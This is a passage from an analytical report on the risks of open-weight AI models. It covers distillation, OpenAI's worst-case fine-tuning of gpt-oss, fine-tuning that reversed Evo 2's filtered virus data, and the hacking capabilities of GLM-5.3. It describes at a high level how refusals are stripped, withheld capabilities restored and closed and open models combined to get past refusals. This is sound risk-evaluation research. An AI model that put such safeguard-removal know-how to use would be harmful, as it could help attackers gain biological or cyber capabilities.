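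*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputed this the next day. Lebovic had tested models on ten hacking scenarios built around real, unpublished vulnerabilities, so developers could not have trained for them. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that some people believed was distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. This was new, as a large Qwen model of the previous generation had scored well on public benchmarks but done far worse on the same test. Newer American models, including Opus 4.7, still beat GLM 5.1.

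Kratsios and Lebovic can both be right, because Kratsios was writing about a model's full performance and Lebovic measured one skill. A student model can also overtake its teacher if its developer adds reinforcement learning. DeepSeek didn't do this with its distilled models, but expected that it would improve them substantially. Lebovic's result therefore doesn't show how much of GLM 5.1's ability, if any, came from Claude.

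In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the more limited claim that distillation could not bring China level with the United States but could narrow the gap to a few months. This is plausible for a company that depends on distillation, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. But the claim is hard to test unless we know how the same company would have done without distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that public evidence does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer.

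Whatever a developer gains in this way can spread further, including outside China, once it publishes its model's weights. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had built its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. If Anthropic's account is correct, American programmers may be using abilities that Moonshot took in part from Claude.

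## gpt-oss: a developer's estimate of the worst fine-tune

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, a team at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then compared it with models people could already use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that the fine-tuned model fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was on the whole only slightly better at biology than existing open models.

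### Testing what an attacker could make

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often a model refuses harmful requests. That rate describes only the released version, and attackers can quickly remove its refusals with a tool such as Heretic.

One of OpenAI's tests requires long written answers about how someone might create a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After OpenAI's extra training, the model scored above the expert level of about 20%.

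Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this difference at several model sizes. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, first gave each model a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Then the team made openly dangerous requests and counted how many the model answered. Multiplying the two results gives a rough score:

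effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is a model's score without its safeguards minus its score with them. Suppose a model gets 80% of the test right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If someone removes its safeguards and it then complies with 95%, its score rises to 0.76, and the gap is 0.72.

In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, so they scored below 0.05, and testing them alone would have shown almost no change with size. Without safeguards, models complied with up to 95% of the requests, and scores rose with size. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. These scores understate the difference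 in knowledge, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning away the safeguards made the Llama models' answers to ordinary trivia questions 10–30 points worse, though larger models suffered less. Abliteration did little or no damage. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy. It rests on the assumption that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, so it may exaggerate the danger. They also found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

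### OpenAI's worst-case versions

Removing safeguards only gives access to what a model can already do. OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss more capable in biology and cybersecurity. It left out a third danger it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI imagined a skilled group of attackers with good training software, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, so the attackers probably lacked expertise more than money.

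OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with the reinforcement-learning software it uses for its own reasoning models. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. OpenAI also trained the biology version to search the web more effectively and to answer specialist questions. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a program or deciphers a message to find hidden text. OpenAI has not released either version.

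For comparison, the team used o3 and three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They got round the open models' refusals but did not train those models further. They also used an absolute standard, OpenAI's "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

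### Results in biology and cybersecurity

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
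| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

In the model card, which covers the final release version, o3 also ranks first on laboratory knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with web access. "Below o3" therefore fairly summarizes OpenAI's own tests, but not every test.

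The extra training improved hacking ability much less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over the original was small enough that it could be due to chance. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues offer two explanations. First, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, but the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and search helped with only 4% of them. Second, most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

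### How the results supported the release

On absolute risk, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of High capability in both domains. OpenAI also judged the marginal risk small, because at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". A later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the 2026 ICLR conference, concludes instead that the net new harm from the release is limited.

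The first conclusion leaves little room for error, because a model somewhat weaker than o3 could still be quite near the High threshold in biology. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one about published lab procedures. In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

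It is also hard to check how near the fine-tuned model came to OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI has not published it. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask whether it should release the model. The review still improved the study. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and added a new test of errors in lab procedures as a result.

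The comparison with other open models was biased against gpt-oss because only gpt-oss had received the extra training. Similar training would probably have raised the other models' scores, so OpenAI may have overestimated how much its release added. But it also underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

The comparison with o3 is less informative about marginal risk. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. This is an upper bound, because OpenAI can detect some of these attempts and close the accounts. A slightly weaker model that nobody can monitor may be more useful to an attacker than o3.

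### Which attackers the estimate covers

The estimate overstates what most criminals and hobbyists could do, since few of them have OpenAI's training software or millions of dollars to spend. A state that can train its own models has less need of gpt-oss. METR identified a case between these two, in which a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and someone else might then adapt that version for harm. OpenAI's exercise did not cover this case, although Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless training in science can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. In effect, they tested one attacker making one derivative, but real derivatives are often built from other derivatives.

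Attackers can also use several models together, with a closed model doing the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and an open model doing the parts the closed one refuses. An outside reviewer suggested estimating how well such a combination would perform. OpenAI declined because most of its test questions are harmless in themselves, and closed models rarely refuse them. The results would therefore be weak evidence about real malicious tasks.

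In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run a test. OpenAI was more explicit than most about skill and money but did not say how long its attacker would keep trying, which can matter a great deal. By OpenAI's own rough projection, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws can make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't.

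The result is a minimum even for the attacker OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that better tools or training could substantially raise the hacking scores. Its training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The team also didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some reason to expect little gain from doing so, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data. But they still list it as a way an attacker might do better.

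### How long the estimate holds

Three weeks after the release, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files for payment. Infosecurity Magazine reported that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write malicious scripts, which then ran on infected computers. ESET had not seen it in any real attack, and NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that it was a research prototype from New York University. PromptLock shows how quickly people can build a tool around a model. It does not show that anyone had exceeded OpenAI's estimate, because writing scripts for a computer that is already infected is a narrower task than attacking a whole network. Its makers also used the smaller version of the model, which OpenAI had not put through the same training as the larger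 one.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a later derivative has passed the estimate. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions, and some of its tests are private.

Research on other models suggests that the hacking estimate was the less reliable of the two. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes fine-tuning that raised a model's scores by an average of 11.4 points across three sets of hacking challenges. gpt-oss may have had less to gain because it had already had long training in using tools. But *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a study of models trained for cybersecurity, found that scores on such challenges depend heavily on the training recipe. If so, one team's failure to improve a model is weak evidence that nobody can. Ordinary developers also want to fix the faults that held gpt-oss back, such as poor use of time and tools, so better software for coding assistants might unintentionally make it better at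 hacking.

Attackers can also train a released model on the outputs of newer ones. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, its hacking scores did not improve. But an attacker in late 2026 could use solutions from much stronger models, including open ones. The distilled versions of R1 showed that training on a newer model's outputs can greatly improve a model that is already public.

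The same progress gives attackers less reason to use gpt-oss. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. By 2026 a well-funded attacker could start from a stronger open model, and gpt-oss would appeal mainly to people with modest hardware. The worst possible fine-tune of gpt-oss has probably become more dangerous since August 2025, but it probably adds less to the harm people could do without it.

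### The ratchet objection

Newer open models came out during OpenAI's study. The main open model for comparison was initially R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. OpenAI then tested the newly released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. This supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

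If every developer takes its rivals' latest open models as the baseline, each release can seem to add little risk while total risk keeps rising. The baseline can't fall, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this, and so do Wallace and colleagues, who advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The steps can add up fast. Suppose that people using open models cause 10 units of harm a month, and that each developer will release a model only if it raises that harm by no more than 10%.

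| Release | Monthly harm before | Monthly harm after | Increase on the previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 11.0 | 12.1 | 10% | 21% |
| Fourth | 13.3 | 14.6 | 10% | 46% |
| Eighth | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% | 114% |

All eight releases pass the test, yet harm more than doubles. If the developers had measured every release against the original 10 units, harm could not have gone above 11. The example assumes defences stay the same. If defenders also benefit from each new model, the total will grow more slowly and might fall.

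The usual reply is that a developer achieves little by withholding a model when others offer an equivalent. Tse and colleagues consider a model's added risk minimal if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, though they add that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm follows. Suppose the fourth developer in the example withholds its model and a rival publishes an equivalent two months later. The world avoids about 1.3 units a month, or 2.7 in all, and loses whatever benefits the model would have brought in that time.

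This reply is convincing for a single developer whose rivals will publish regardless. It is weaker if the rivals apply the same 10% rule, because each release then permits the next. If the fourth model were withheld, the fifth developer could go only to 14.6 units instead of 16.1, which would set the whole series back a step. The reply also doesn't answer the objection about the total, because eight developers can each be right that holding back alone would change little and still produce a result that none of them would have approved at the start.

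A fixed limit would stop the ratchet, and OpenAI's High threshold is meant to be one. But it binds only OpenAI, and outsiders can't verify it. Tse and colleagues propose stricter testing for open models that match or exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. That standard also moves, because closed models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues, even small open models may reach High capability. If a rival has already released such a model, OpenAI's two tests will conflict, because the comparison will favour release while the threshold rules it out.

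## Evo 2: withholding dangerous data from a biology model

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and the chip company NVIDIA released Evo 2, an open-weight AI model of DNA. As a safeguard, its developers left some viruses out of the training data so that the model would know little about them. Later that year two groups of researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on such viruses and restored some of the missing ability. Neither group showed that its fine-tuned model could help anyone make a weapon.

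### What a genome model does

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which biologists write as a long string using four letters. A genome model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter and adjusting its weights when it is wrong. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants and animals, including humans. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights.

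Scientists can use the model to judge a mutation, which may be harmful if the model assigns the changed gene a very low probability. They can also use it to write new DNA one letter at a time.

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, quote the developers as wanting to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

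Unlike a chatbot, Evo 2 has no trained refusal that abliteration could remove. Anyone who wants the missing ability has to train it into the model, which takes data, computing and some skill. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a March 2026 progress report, describes tests in which the released model predicted human viruses poorly and produced "effectively random" sequences when testers tried to generate viral proteins. The tests did not cover the model after fine-tuning.

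### Putting the viruses back

Black and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. They fine-tuned another copy on phages to check whether any improvement came from the human viruses in particular. They withheld their code and some details of the method.

Their first measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better:

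perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each letter that actually came next. A model that gives all four letters equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1.

They also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape antibodies. No version had been trained on that virus. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so random guessing would score 0.5.

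| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 viruses | Perplexity on 12 unseen viruses | Score on escape mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on phages | 3.73 | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The drop to 2.16 mainly shows that the model had learned the genomes it trained on. On unseen viruses it was still close to guessing. The typical probability it gave the right letter rose from about 26% to 28%, and its advantage over the phage version was not statistically significant. The 0.59 is better evidence that some ability carried over to a new virus, but a specialist tool published in 2023 scored 0.8. For this task, the modified Evo 2 would add little for anyone who could use the specialist tool. Black and colleagues point out that one general model might help with many other tasks, but they did not test this.

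They tested only prediction. They did not have the model design a virus, and they did no laboratory work, so the scores are not direct evidence about real-world harm. They also had to cut the amount of DNA the model could process at once from a million letters to about 4,000, which may have hurt its performance. An average score may also be the wrong measure, because someone who intends harm can tolerate many failures.

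In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that the same model recovered faster, but only for viruses closely related to those used in fine-tuning. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one data-centre chip, it predicted sequences from an unseen species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind included in its original training data. For more distant relatives, much longer training reduced perplexity by about 20% in one case and made no significant difference in another.

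Wei and colleagues also compared the model's ranking of mutations with the mutations' measured effects. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. That is weak, but close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. The researchers could get a similar correlation from the internal activity of the unmodified Evo 2, so the filter had not removed all the relevant information from the model. They say their results do not show that the model is a real-world threat.

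Neither study could measure how much of the lost ability had returned, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using protein models instead, which learn from the chains of amino acids that genes encode. They trained models from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

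Filtering had more effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.20 in the unfiltered models but only 0.07 in the filtered ones. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by the same amount.

But fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, with less than 0.5% as much data as the original training used. Even for the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, most of which is public. Like the earlier studies, this one measured performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

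### Filtering a language model

The effects of filtering seemed to last longer in a language model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did about as well on unrelated subjects as without filtering.

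The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. A model could get 46% of them right by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Defences added after the original training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can weaken a model's refusals, did not bring the missing knowledge back. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the study, rated filtering and giving auditors full access to a model as the two most important safeguards for open-weight models.

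The filtered models could still use the missing information when a passage in the prompt contained it, and a search tool could supply such passages automatically. Another form of training, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the passage may not need the model. This point is convincing for simple facts, but less so if the model can combine several passages or apply them to a problem better than the person could.

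### Why the results differ

The results are closer than they first appear. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with much weaker defences, and they acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing, similar to the cost of restoring their largest protein model.

The main difference is that viral sequences are largely public and already in a form that a biological model can learn from, while text for retraining a language model has to be found, judged and assembled by people who understand it. The benchmark and training text that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material was only a fairly harmless substitute. They think collecting good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

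The two kinds of model also learn different things. Closely related viruses have similar genomes, so training on some helps a model predict others. Learning one fact about laboratory work probably helps a model less with learning another.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of Evo 2's filter did not last because the filter removed only a niche topic, whereas the one in *Deep Ignorance* removed a whole scientific field. The newer protein study by Maiwald and colleagues counts against this explanation. Its broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5% of the data, but could still be reversed with few resources.

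Some people who have the withheld data can't yet fine-tune a model on it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models are lowering this barrier too, because they can help users undo the filtering. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

### The wider set of biological tools

Evo 2 is unusual in having any safeguard. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards in only 3% of them.

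*Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an index that the research organisation RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The two organisations assessed 57 leading tools for dangerous capabilities and potential misuse. They rated 13 as Red (high concern) and 15 as Amber (needing a closer look). Several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open.

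These ratings describe what someone might do with a tool, so a Red rating does not mean that anyone has misused it. The open tools rated Red are also part of the baseline for judging Evo 2, so restoring an ability in Evo 2 adds little risk if one of those tools already does the task better.

RAND is building a successor to the index that it will update continuously. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments.

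### Laboratory skill as a barrier

A biology model produces predictions and sequences. Turning a sequence into a working organism requires equipment, materials and practical skill. Some of that skill is tacit, like the skill involved in training R1.

When Arc's own researchers used a fine-tuned Evo 2 to design new phages, only 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked, or about 6%. They were experts working with a genome of just 11 genes. But the experiment showed that a genome model can design a functioning virus. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, written soon after Evo 2's release, had pointed out that nobody had tested any of the model's genomes in living cells.

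Researchers disagree about how far AI lowers the skill barrier. In 2024 RAND reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In tests that year, OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored below experts on practical laboratory knowledge.

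More recent assessments are also mixed. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND roadmap on AI and biological weapons, said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra was more concerned about open biological tools and data than about those that drug companies keep private. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because language models and open tools can help people search the literature and solve problems in their work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes AI agents that can use specialised tools and carry out complex tasks on their own. People who use such agents may need less expertise to operate the tools.

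None of these assessments compares how novices perform in a laboratory with and without a model, which would be the most direct way to measure this part of the marginal risk. Most people who could download Evo 2 probably still lack the laboratory skill to misuse it. Lack of skill is much less of an obstacle for trained biologists, who may also gain more from a design tool than novices would.

### Scientific benefits and other safeguards

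By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2 from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times. Researchers have used it to study how variants of one gene contribute to the risk of Alzheimer's disease and to identify harmful mutations in farm animals. One group distilled it into a smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. Designed phages might eventually treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Open weights also allowed outsiders to test Evo 2's safeguard and find its weaknesses.

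Filtering makes a model less useful to scientists, because knowledge of viruses helps them design vaccines and gene therapies. Some researchers are trying to reduce this loss by training models in a way that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small, removable part of the weights. A developer could then publish the model without that part and give vetted scientists the complete version.

Governments and research institutions could also restrict access to the most dangerous data. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at a viral family mainly by training on that family, and that training on other families helped little. Keeping data on a newly discovered pathogen private could therefore limit later fine-tunes as well as the original model. It would do little about the many viral sequences already public.

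## GLM-5.3: a delayed release and the spread of cyber capability

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model that can find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. By then Anthropic had been restricting access to a similar closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, for four months. Both companies gave selected partners access first, so some defenders had time to fix software before anyone could download such a model.

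| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and offers it only to selected defenders |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| July | Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 and promises its weights by 27 July |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds its weights for two weeks |
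| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights, and modified copies appear within days |
| September | The US government and Anthropic publish their tests of GLM-5.3 |
| Late October | The security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute publish theirs |

In Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders. Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that such models would shorten the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack.

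### New ability from an old base

Z.ai writes on GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training.

Z.ai trained the model with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1, but on long jobs instead of short questions. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai put the model in simulated workspaces and rewarded it for finishing a task, such as finding out why a program had slowed down and fixing it. The company needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built many of them. A separate agent graded the results. Z.ai relied on a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

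Z.ai calls the model's hacking skill "emergent", but the company had deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The surprise was how much better the model became at the next step, exploiting them. Z.ai's own scores show the difference:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws in source code and confirming them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
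| ExploitBench | How far a model gets in turning a flaw into an exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploits completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 293 |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. The assessment described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced a model with more than twice GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. CAISI's test was accurate for the released version, but it could not show how much more capable the same base model would become with further training.

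Few outsiders could have done this training, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and Z.ai has not disclosed the new training data. Still, the result is another reason to think OpenAI's hacking estimate for gpt-oss may have been too low, although the two models differ too much in size for a direct comparison.

### The lag as preparation time

Capability lag matters in cybersecurity because defenders can use it to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, and four months later an open model can too. Defenders with access to the closed model have about 17 weeks to find the flaws in their software, fix them and get customers to install the fixes. If each step takes six weeks, they need 18 weeks, and some customers are still exposed when the open model is released. If the lag were eight months, they would finish about four months before the release.

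In July, before GLM-5.3 existed, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The range comes from two tests. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence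 because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

AISI also found that the open models were cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, and so may not need the best model.

CAISI combined several benchmarks into one scale. It used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the pattern of successes. The scale works like this:

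ratio of odds = 10^(d / 400)

Here d is the difference between two models' scores. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the same task about 91% of the time. CAISI expresses the result as a lag by comparing the open model with American models released on known dates.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 by this measure, so it was about four months behind the American companies. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind too. Z.ai had therefore improved its model a lot without narrowing the gap. CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted users could use, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

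### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Anthropic used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference too small to rank them with confidence.

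On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none. Anthropic also had researchers work with the model on real software in isolated environments. In one session, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit over the course of a day, with less than an hour of human attention. In another, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, using 20 minutes of a researcher's time and $20.40 of computing. The researchers were specialists, so these sessions are better evidence of how much expert time the model can save than of what a beginner could do with it.

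Mythos Preview was nearly five months old when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so Anthropic's result agrees fairly well with CAISI's estimate. GLM-5.3 still trailed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, cite Z.ai's own figure of 78.0% for Mythos 5, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

### Kimi K3's weaker result

The lag also depends on which open model is compared with the closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and the two models tied on a broad index of useful tasks from the firm Artificial Analysis, but their hacking results were far apart. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench. With their outer safeguards switched off, the best closed models did so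 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had been given access. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

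DeepLearning.AI's article on GLM-5.3 used Kimi K3's result to suggest that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That suggestion was reasonable in August, but later tests of GLM-5.3 have made it outdated. Anyone who predicted GLM-5.3's hacking ability from Kimi K3's general ability would have been badly wrong.

### Why test scores can mislead

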